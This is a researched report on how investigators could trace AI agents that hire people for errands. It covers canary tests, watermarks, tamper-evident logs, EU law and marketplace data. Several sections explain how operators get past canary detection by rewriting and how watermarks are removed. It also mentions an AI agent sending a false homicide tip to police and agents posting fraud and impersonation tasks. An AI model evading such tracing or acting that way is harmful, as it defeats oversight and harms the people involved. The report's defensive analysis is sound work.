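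These estimates of lost performance are rough. Some of the cyber results rest on as few as 28 runs, and planting canaries changed the success rate unpredictably even without rewriting. The estimates also come from settings with more planted properties than those in the table, so they don't show how much performance an operator would lose by bringing the conversation figure down to 19.2%.

### Ignoring suspicious messages

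An operator could also have the agent ignore any message that might contain a canary. But the planted properties are ordinary, so an operator who doesn't know which ones were drawn has to discard every message that contains enough properties from the full list, including many innocent ones.

In the strictest test on conversations, with nine properties planted and six required, an operator who did this would have discarded 84.0% of the unmarked conversations. The figure was 45.9% for web pages and 42.7% for cyber tasks. A scam that ignored five out of every six people who replied would probably not be worth running. An operator who needs only one parcel delivered can still succeed after losing most of the freelancers who respond, so this deterrent is weakest for errands like the one in the parcel case.

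### How far to trust the figures

All the conversations were synthetic. Chocron and colleagues generated 200,000 of them with a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly about everyday requests for help, and a language model also inserted the canaries. Real freelancers misspell words, send half-sentences and switch languages, so the classifier might do worse on their messages, and its false-positive rate might also change.

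In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, and neither test had controls of matching length. The classifier may have found more properties in the marked examples partly because it had more text to read. The false-positive rate for cyber tasks is based on only 150 sessions, so a single mistaken match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The study excludes agents that run on self-hosted models. It also excludes providers that collude with the operator or let someone tamper with their logs.

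### Fifteen hundred innocent sessions

A false-positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but the provider has to apply it to every session in the time window. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions, of which one belongs to the agent that the police are looking for. The number of innocent sessions on the list is then about

100,000 × 0.015 = 1,500

The list probably includes the right session too, but the chance of picking it at random is less than 1 in 1,500. The strictest setting for conversations lowers the false-positive rate to 0.2% and the number of innocent sessions on the list to about 200, but the provider would then find the right session only 79.0% of the time, even if no one tried to thwart the search. With a million sessions in the window, the first list would contain 15,000 innocent sessions and the second 2,000.

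A list like this is a starting point for the provider's own staff and is not nearly enough to accuse anyone. Chocron and colleagues similarly compare it to the alerts from an intrusion detector, which someone then has to review. They also want the threshold to reflect what would happen to a person whose session matched by mistake.

The police could shorten the list by repeating the test on the next reply with a fresh set of properties. If chance matches in the two rounds were independent, about 22 of the 1,500 innocent sessions (1.5%) would remain. After a third round there would probably be none. The right session would survive all three rounds about 90% of the time without countermeasures, 57% after generic rephrasing and less than 1% after informed rewriting. These figures are calculated from the published rates, and nobody tested repeated rounds in the study. Assuming independence also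 makes the test look more accurate than it is, because a long and varied conversation is more likely than a short one to match by chance in every round.

Anything else the police know would also help. The provider could check which of the 1,500 sessions involved a parcel, which might leave a handful.

A long random code has practically no chance of appearing in an unrelated session, so a provider searching for that exact string would get one match or none. The police would need semantic canaries, which produce long lists of matches, mainly against operators trying to avoid being found.

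### When only the message is left

In the parcel case as it actually happened, the police arrive after the break-in and the client has stopped replying, so no agent will read anything they plant. Most investigations will probably begin this way, and the canary protocol was not designed for them. The argument below is based on what a provider's log would contain, not on a result of the study.

The police could give each provider the wording on the freelancer's phone and ask it to search its stored outputs from the period before the client posted the errand. A sentence like "leave the box at reception before noon" might match many sessions, but a long passage that includes the building's address and a description of the parcel would match very few. An exact match to such a passage would be strong evidence that the session produced the errand.

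The freelancer's own replies might be even more useful. Chocron and colleagues count any passage of the agent's input as an exact-text canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window. If she asked the client at 11:42 whether the entrance was the blue door by the bike racks, her question would be a canary. The police would have her exact words and a window of a few minutes to search. The window for the text of the errand would be much wider, since the model may have written it hours or days before the operator's software posted it.

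The search would fail if the operator's software had changed the text on the way, but the provider could look for similar meanings instead. Krishna and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2023, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They wanted to know whether an AI had written a text, whereas the police need to find one session. A search for similar meanings could return the sessions of everyone who had recently asked an AI for help with a delivery. The success rates in the canary tests don't apply here, because they depend on properties that an investigator chose at random.

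A match could also point to the wrong person. The freelancer might have pasted the errand into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam, in which case her own session would contain the full text. The provider could usually rule this out by checking whether the text first appeared in the input or the output. It should also check the operator's session this way, because the operator might have typed the errand and asked the model to correct the grammar. The output would then match the message on the freelancer's phone, but the instruction would have come from a person.

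If the police found nothing, they could conclude very little. The client might have used a self-hosted model or a provider that the police didn't ask. The provider might already have deleted the session, or a person might have written the errand without any AI.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

If the provider does find the session, the operator's lawyer may ask whether anyone has edited it since, and an ordinary log is poor evidence that nobody has. Oswal and Cadeddu point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that the party whose behaviour is in question usually writes, stores and displays the record. They consider this adequate for fixing bugs but not for a dispute.

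A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The usual method is a hash chain, which uses the same kind of fingerprint as the chained records in Hood's draft. Each entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint, and the vertical bars mean that one piece of text follows another:

| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint |
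| --- | --- | --- |
| *e*₁ | 09:10, the operator's request to the agent | *h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁) |
| *e*₂ | 09:14, the errand that the model wrote | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| *e*₃ | 11:43, the model's answer about the blue door | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

If someone later alters the errand in the second entry, anyone who recomputes *h*₂ will get a different result from the one in the log. The forger can replace *h*₂, but then *h*₃ no longer fits and must be replaced too. Deleting the second entry causes the same problem. A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from that point on, so the chain protects the record only if an outsider, such as an auditor or a court, already has a copy of *h*₃.

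Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which has built a system of this kind for companies that run agents. It records each decision about whether an agent may take an action, chains the entries together, and signs them with a key that never leaves a separate key-management service. A customer can export the records and check them with a tool that doesn't rely on Aurite's systems. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again, and that only a person holding an earlier export could prove the change. The system is running in private pilots, and they report no measurements of how well it works.

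Even a carefully built chain can't establish that the log includes every event. The first two entries would still pass every check if nobody had ever entered the 11:43 answer, or if someone had removed the last entry before an outsider received *h*₃. And if the agent sent a message through a channel that the logging software didn't cover, the missing message would leave no gap in the chain.

Oswal and Cadeddu warn that every record in a set can pass verification even when other records are missing. They made a mistake of this kind themselves. Exports from their system include a field for whether the export is complete, and they found that this field has to default to "false" rather than "true" when the software can't tell.

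Investigators therefore have to look for omissions by comparing the operator's log with records that others keep. The payment firm may have a record of a $25 payment and the freelancer a message from the client, both from a morning when the operator's log has no entries. The provider's bill could also help, since the number of calls billed should roughly match the number in the log.

### How long the text survives

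A live canary search only requires the provider to keep its logs for hours, or days at most. The 30-day default retention period that Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic in 2025 would be more than enough. A search that starts from an old message could easily happen after the relevant log has been deleted.

Anthropic keeps logs longer when it detects a policy breach, but this might not help much in the parcel case, since a filter is unlikely to flag a polite request to deliver a box. Retention periods are also company policies, and a provider can shorten them to save money or reassure customers about privacy.

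If the operator had an agreement under which the provider stores nothing, there would be no old outputs to search. A live search might still be possible if the police told the provider what to look for before sending the canary. Chocron and colleagues note that providers already run lightweight classifiers on live traffic to enforce their safety rules. The researchers' own design keeps the data needed for the search in a short-lived cache. Even a brief cache is storage, so the agreement would probably have to allow it.

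| How the agent gets its model | Live canary search | Search for an old message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted, with a 30-day log | Possible | Possible only if the request arrives within 30 days |
| Hosted, with nothing stored | Possible only if the provider checks calls as they arrive | Impossible |
| Self-hosted | Impossible through a provider | Impossible through a provider |

### What European law will require

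The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs from "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market, which may not be the company hosting the underlying model. Its "deployer" is close to what this report calls an operator.

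Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the *Article 12* page of the European Commission's online guide. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs for at least six months. This duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty, also with a six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit.

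None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

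Many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model if the company lawfully sold at least one unit before that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

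The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. But the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a new rule that lets the European Commission limit certain requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to decide the details.

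Keeping logs for six months instead of 30 days would help the police considerably in the parcel case, but the rule might not cover the agent. A company that sold an agent specifically for selecting freelancers might have to comply, because recruitment is one of the listed uses. A general-purpose assistant that hired someone for an errand probably would not count as high-risk. Even where the rule applies, Article 12 requires a record of events, so a company might satisfy it by logging that the agent had posted a job, without keeping the words of the posting.

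The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, the power to order companies under its supervision to retain data. Such an order could stop a provider from deleting a session that the Office needed to check the provider's compliance with the Act. The police could not get that session through the Office, however, because the Office may use what it collects this way only for the purposes of the Act. They would need their own legal order before the provider deleted the log.

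## The case for marking the instruction itself

A legal order for a log has to go to a particular provider, but the errand on the freelancer's phone doesn't identify the provider. Chocron and colleagues point out that there was also no standard way to identify the provider from the traffic in July's attack on Hugging Face. Supporters of marking want the message itself to contain a mark identifying its origin, so that the police could test the errand and learn whose model wrote it, even if the marketplace had never asked for an agent ID.

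The two main techniques are signed metadata, which is a record stored in a file alongside the content, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the content itself. An errand typed into a web form is plain text, with no file to hold metadata, so only a watermark could mark it.

### Signed metadata

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that follows the standard writes a short record of how it made an image and signs that record together with a fingerprint of the image. Anyone with C2PA software can then check whether somebody has altered the image. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one.

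According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic attaches such a record to image files that Claude makes or processes. If the agent in the parcel case had sent the freelancer a map with the reception desk circled, the police could have put the file through Anthropic's free checker and learned that Claude had been involved. Camera makers use the same standard, so the photograph she sent back might also carry a signed record, which could help show when she left the parcel.

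Metadata is easy to lose by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the causes. A freelancer who takes a screenshot of the map, for example, creates a new image without the record. Sharing a file can also hide its mark from the people meant to see it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test covered only one video, and figures for ordinary text messages are harder to find.

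### Patterns in the words

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several tokens would work equally well. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose. A watermarking system computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words. Someone with the key can later check whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

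Google DeepMind described its SynthID-Text system in *Nature* in 2024 and has used it in its Gemini models. To choose each token, the software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using the key to score them. The detector recomputes the scores for a finished text and checks whether their average is too high to be chance. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude.

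The arithmetic is simpler in a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software nudges the model towards green. To test a text, the detector counts the green tokens and computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text would contain γ*T* green tokens on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance, so *z* is how many standard deviations *g* is above the average.

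Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the text to 70%.

| Tokens (*T*) | Green tokens (*g*) | Expected by chance (γ*T*) | *z* | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2 | About 1 in 44 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 | 4 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 400 | 280 | 200 | 8 | Less than 1 in a quadrillion |

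The watermark is equally strong in every row, and only the length differs. Because *z* grows with the square root of the length, it takes four times as much text to double the score.

### Nineteen words are too few

Twenty-five tokens is about nineteen words, which is enough to ask someone to leave a box at a reception desk before noon and send a photograph. If the marketplace treated a score of 2 as a match and tested 10,000 postings written by people, it would wrongly flag about 230 of them. Requiring a score of 4 would flag almost no postings written by people, but it would also miss more than 99% of marked postings of this length.

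Instructions for real errands would probably score lower, because the watermark works only where there is a choice of words. Anthropic explains that it cannot work where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*". Street addresses, times and surnames leave just as little choice. If half of the 25 tokens were of this kind and were green only by chance, the expected score would fall to 1, and about one in six unmarked texts would score at least that high.

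Each company also has its own key, so the police would have to try several detectors. With ten detectors and a threshold of 2, about one unmarked errand in five would match at least one. The police can't reliably use a watermark on a message this short to work out which provider to ask.

Testing several messages together could improve the odds of detecting a mark. Adi, the agent that tried to hire the reporter Reece Rogers, sent him ten messages in a day. Ten messages of 25 tokens each would together score about 6.3, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high is below one in a billion. The marketplace could pool all of a client's postings in the same way. Repeated stock phrases would add little, because the same words in the same order get the same scores each time. The method also assumes that one company's models wrote everything in the pool.

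### A company's name, seldom an account

A strong watermark match usually identifies the company or model family. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover the user, the organisation or the chat. The police would still need the provider's logs to find the session and account.

Chan and colleagues note that watermarks and content metadata could also embed an agent ID. This is fairly easy with C2PA, because a signed record has room for one. It is harder with a text watermark, because distinguishing more accounts takes longer text. Suppose a provider gave each of a million accounts its own key. A 100-token message that scored 4 against the right key would, by chance, score at least 4 against about 32 of the others. At 200 tokens there would probably be no false matches, but few messages assigning an errand are that long. Anyone with access to the keys could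 also trace whatever people wrote with the model's help, including an anonymous complaint about an employer.

A watermark also doesn't show whose idea the errand was. If the operator wrote the instruction in another language and had Claude translate it, Claude would choose every English word, and the watermark would be as strong as if the agent had thought of the errand itself. If the operator wrote it in English and asked only for grammar corrections, Claude might change too few words for the watermark to be detected. And a freelancer who had known about the break-in all along could ask a chatbot to write her an "instruction" afterwards. Its watermark would be genuine, so the police would have to check with the marketplace that the message had reached her before the delivery.

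### When people repeat the instruction

A text watermark depends on the order of the words, so it survives copying and pasting, and even retyping if the typist doesn't change the wording.

Speech is harder. An agent that makes phone calls may use one company's language model for the words and another's software for the voice. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that Claude's marks don't cover audio, because Claude doesn't generate any. If somebody recorded the call, the police could test a transcript, but each score also depends on the words before it, so a transcription error spoils more than one score. If each score depends on the previous four tokens, one wrong token spoils five scores. An error in every tenth token would reduce half the scores to chance, and the 100-token message in the table would score 2 instead of 4.

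Most calls go unrecorded, and people seldom repeat instructions word for word. If the freelancer asked her brother to "drop this at number 14 before lunch", the words would be her own and carry no watermark. The police would have to work back to the first written copy. In a 2023 follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, any watermark can be removed without noticeably damaging the content.

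So the police can conclude almost nothing from a missing mark. The message may have been too short, or someone may have reworded it. The model may have come from a company that doesn't mark its text or whose detector the police didn't try. If the model is self-hosted, the operator controls the software that adds the watermark. Software that looks for AI-generated content without relying on a mark is no substitute. According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026), the EU's code of practice on marking acknowledges that such tools are not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

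### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

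The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50 of the AI Act. By 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the part on marking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, while xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list. If the Act covers its system, a company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and show that its own methods are adequate.

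The code generally calls for two layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). In the green-list example, a 200-token text would score about 5.7, so the code requires marks roughly where they start to be good evidence. The parcel errand is an eighth of that length, so it is exempt. Anthropic goes further than the code and watermarks all text from supported models, so an errand written by Claude might still carry a faint watermark.

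The code should also spare investigators from trying one detector after another. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers now have to upload an image to each AI company's system separately. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a common interface that forwards each query to the right company. Law enforcement will have free access without volume limits. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists because detection is less reliable there. A detector may also export its result with a digital signature, a fingerprint of the content and the time of the test, which would help police prove in court what they tested. Anthropic's text detector is still in private preview, but police forces can apply to use it.

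For a short errand, another part of Article 50 could matter more. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines interpret this as requiring an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). A sentence such as "I am an AI agent working for this company" would give the freelancer, and later the police, far more information than a watermark in a nineteen-word instruction could. But the guidelines are not binding, and anyone who controls what the agent posts can delete the sentence.

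The guidelines also exempt purely machine-to-machine communication from marking. If one instance planned the break-in and told another to hire the freelancer, the law would not require a mark on the message between them, even though it would reveal more than the message to the freelancer.

### Careless operators and signed instructions

Despite these limits, supporters of marking can argue that marks are worth having because many harmful messages come from people who aren't hiding anything. One example is the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic now watermarks that model's text. If the police thought to test a similar tip today, and it was long enough for the test to work, they could contact Anthropic at once instead of waiting for the company to notice.

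Marking can also work the other way round, with honest clients signing their instructions so that unsigned ones look suspicious. A delivery company could sign every job it posts, and the marketplace could tell freelancers who signed it. Caller-ID authentication uses the same idea, and email providers use a version of it. Since February 2024, Gmail has required bulk senders to authenticate the mail they send to its users, and may reject messages that fail the check. The signature only shows which internet domain takes responsibility for a message, so spammers can authenticate their mail too.

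The more honest clients sign their errands, the more suspicious an unsigned one would look. Suppose that one errand in 10,000 serves a crime and that criminals never sign. If nine in ten honest clients signed, about one unsigned errand in 1,000 would be criminal. That might justify a quick check by the marketplace, although nearly all the clients it checked would be innocent. If only one honest client in ten signed, about one unsigned errand in 9,000 would be criminal, which is barely higher than the rate for all errands.

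## The case for starting from the person, the payment and the marketplace

Someone has to carry out an errand whether or not it is signed. In the parcel case, cameras recorded the freelancer's face, her phone holds the client's messages, and she has an account where she expects to receive $25. The case for starting an investigation with her is that none of these records depends on the cooperation of the AI or its provider. Police can examine her phone and order the marketplace and the payment firm to hand over records before they know whether a person or an AI wrote the errand.

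### Who answers for an agent

This approach fits a common legal view that the people and companies behind an agent are responsible for what it does. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that liability often depends on what someone intended. Today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a person might escape liability by leaving the harmful part to an agent. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare someone's conduct with what the law expects, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. They call the people who design, deploy and use AI "the real parties in interest".

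On this view, a trace can succeed without reaching the model. If investigators can show that a company's agent hired the freelancer and that the company took too little care over what the agent could do, a court hearing a claim for damages may not need to know which session led to the errand.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar position in *The Phantom Agent*. They think the law can attribute an AI agent's conduct without making the agent a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the law might attribute the conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users. This gives investigators several parties to examine, but it doesn't settle which should be held responsible for a particular parcel.

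The case for starting from the person is weakest when investigators can't find anyone behind the agent. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, always through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it.

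A more ordinary version of the problem arises whenever an agent hires someone. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* explains that the agent can't be a party to the contract. The freelancer's contract could instead be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the marketplace. A freelancer who doesn't get her $25 needs to know who owns the client account, just as the police do.

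### What one marketplace recorded

How much investigators can learn from a marketplace depends on what it records, and Mehta and Deshkumar examined this on RentAHuman. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site launched, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks. Many were open to more than one worker, so together they offered 12,049 places.

Each client account had an ID whose prefix showed how the client connected to the site. Clients posted 204 of the tasks through the ordinary web page, 52 through programs using an API key, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call the last two routes programmatic channels, and these account for 99 tasks, or 32.7% of the total.

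Some of the 99 look very much like the work of software. One account posted 20 tasks under three different names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another client told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, an address every computer uses for itself. Results sent there would never leave the worker's computer, but a program set up to collect them on its own machine could easily give out that address by mistake.

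Still, a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI acted on its own. A person can use an API key or approve each step an agent takes. The count can also be too low, because an agent that uses the web page through a browser looks like any other visitor.

The two researchers separately judged whether each task was relevant to security and sorted the relevant ones into six kinds of abuse. They agreed closely, with scores of 0.86 for relevance and 0.81 for the kind of abuse, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

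| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with up to 500 places |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | "Assistance" with one-time passwords |
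| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The table lists 35 abusive tasks in total, but the paper's test of screening rules includes 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Depending on the count, about one task in nine or one in six was abusive. The abstract also gives $25 as the median price of the abusive tasks, but this is the median for all tasks on the site, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars.

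Some of the "reconnaissance" is hard to tell from ordinary errands. An agent called Clawdia requested that someone meet a particular man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Both researchers marked this as relevant to security. It may have been a joke or a kindness, but someone planning an ambush would also request a delivery to a named person at a fixed time and place.

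### What the workers could see

The site's server assigned the prefix according to how the client logged in, so a client could not choose a more innocent one. The prefix was therefore a fairly reliable record that software had posted a task. RentAHuman's separate field for the type of client was wrong or at least unhelpful, because it contained "human" for all 99 tasks from programmatic channels.

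Names were unreliable too, since clients could change them. A worker saw only her own task, not its purpose. In the parcel case, the freelancer couldn't have told the police that she was working for an AI, but they could have learned from the marketplace that the errand came from a program.

### Seven rules for screening tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules to test whether a marketplace could have caught the abusive tasks before anyone accepted them. Five flag wording about creating accounts, sharing passwords, getting past login codes, impersonating people or following social media accounts. The other two flag clients who want to talk or pay outside the site, and tasks that offer many places at a low price.

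Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of which was harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 tasks, so the result shows that simple rules can describe known abuse, but not how well the rules would work on new tasks. The researchers also did not count obvious spam and test postings as false positives, and they acknowledge that a careful client could reword a task to get past the rules.

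The rule that flags tasks with many openings at a low price caught 34 of the 51 abusive tasks. It works against people who want 500 followers or 100 email accounts. The parcel errand needs one worker, pays an ordinary price and is politely worded, so none of the seven rules would catch it.

### What has changed on the site since February

The February figures cover a single day on a very new site, and clients had posted 57.1% of the tasks during its first week. A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), covers more tasks. YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that were requests for a worker to do something.

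By then, 71 of the RentAHuman tasks carried a label identifying the client as an agent or bot. Workers on those tasks had some warning, which almost nobody had in February. But the labels come from the clients or the platform, and YeckehZaare stresses that they don't establish who designed or controlled a task. The 71 tasks were posted under only 19 client names. They made up about 9% of the total, compared with the 32.7% that came through programmatic channels in February. The difference could mean that people had replaced agents as the main clients, or that many agents still carried the wrong label.

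The payment methods seem to have changed too. At launch, workers received stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. By July 2026, the site was using cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST, which checked the payment page. This helps investigators a good deal, because a card or bank account normally has a name attached. RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles and payments held in escrow, meaning the money is set aside until the job is done. It suggests errands such as collecting a package.

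YeckehZaare found that workers were asked for identifying information in 30.9% of the tasks and for a photograph in 37.1%. A marketplace like this can give investigators plenty of evidence about the worker they have already found but little about the client.

### People hired online for sabotage

Police have much more experience with human handlers who recruit strangers online. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people working for the Russian state have recruited people, particularly on the messaging app Telegram, to carry out sabotage across Europe. The recruits often know as little about their client as the freelancer does, though most know they are committing a crime.

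One such case began in June 2023, when Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer in Leicester, joined a Telegram channel for supporters of the Wagner Group, a Russian military organisation that Britain later banned as terrorist. According to the judge's remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike offered him money for "missions". He passed one to a contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited a friend, who brought in two more men. On 20 March 2024 they set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that handled aid for Ukraine, causing about £1.3 million of damage.

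The Crown Prosecution Service relied on CCTV, traffic cameras and phone data, which led to a car registered in its driver's own name. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire. Counter Terrorism Policing extracted 56 gigabytes of data from his phone, including 5,702 instant messages. The data showed that he had been in contact with the two Telegram accounts. Officers also found plans for further attacks in Mayfair, which the arrests prevented.

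In May 2025 a man known as "EL" or "El Money" used Telegram to hire Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, to burn a car that had belonged to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Two fires at houses linked to Starmer followed. The judge in *Rex v Roman Lavrynovych, Petro Pochynok, Stanislav Carpiuc* (Central Criminal Court, 2026) found that Lavrynovych had never met EL, didn't know who he was and hadn't asked why EL wanted the car burned.

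| | Leyton warehouse | Fires linked to Starmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First arrest | 21 days after the fire | 5 days after the first fire |
| Last arrest among those sentenced | 134 days after the fire | 9 days after the first fire |
| Physical evidence | CCTV, traffic cameras, the car's registration | CCTV, DNA on a petrol can, white spirit on a pair of trainers |
| Evidence from phones | Earl's messages with two Telegram accounts | Recruitment, instructions and a promise of payment |
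| Handler | Two account names linked to Wagner | One account name |

In both cases police quickly found the people who had set the fires, and the phones showed that somebody else had given the orders, but no handler stood trial. The judge in the Leyton case said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". In the Starmer case, El Money's identity "was never revealed and he was not charged", the Associated Press (2026) reported after the trial. A BBC investigation went further up the chain than the prosecution had, connecting the fires to a wider campaign by the Russian state.

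Investigators could link the Leyton handler to Wagner partly because Wagner had advertised him. A Telegram channel that served as Wagner's mouthpiece had published at least eight notices inviting people in Europe to contact Privet Bot. An AI agent that hires through a marketplace doesn't need to build a following this way, so police might not have a similar clue.

### How often the trail reaches the handler

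Two British cases are too few to give a success rate. The largest dataset comes from two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Slovakia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that by February 2026 they had counted 151 incidents connected to Russia in Europe over four years and identified 172 perpetrators. About 95% of them had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and only one case involved serving members of the Russian security services.

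ICCT doesn't report how often police identified the handler, but these figures suggest that the people police catch are overwhelmingly recruits. The dataset probably makes tracing look easier than it is, since it can only include incidents that somebody connected to Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators, so in most cases they had no perpetrator's phone to examine.

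A connection can also take years to emerge. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT and GLOBSEC added in their latest update, 29 dated from before the summer of 2025. They had missed these mainly because many cases become public only when an investigation ends or new evidence appears.

Police tracing a crime to an AI would have less time than this. If the AI provider had deleted its logs after 30 days, the Leyton investigators would have had nine days after Earl's arrest to search his phone, translate the Russian messages and get an order to the right company. They arrested the last two arsonists more than three months after the logs would have been deleted. The Starmer investigators, who made their first arrest within five days, would have had plenty of time.

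### Proof of work and unpaid wages

Handlers can't watch the work in person, so they rely on photos and videos that can later serve as evidence. El Money would pay only for a video of the burning car, and in Leyton one of the arsonists live-streamed the fire to Earl. An AI agent needs such recordings even more because it can't visit the building at all. When the freelancer sends her client a photograph from the reception desk to prove that she delivered the parcel, the police can also use it to show that she was reporting to someone.

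In YeckehZaare's data, 56.9% of the tasks with an agent or bot label asked for photographs, compared with 35.1% of those labelled "human". The difference may not be reliable, because the agent and bot tasks came from only 20 client names and many of the tasks were research fieldwork. But it is what one would expect if clients that cannot look for themselves depend more on photographs.

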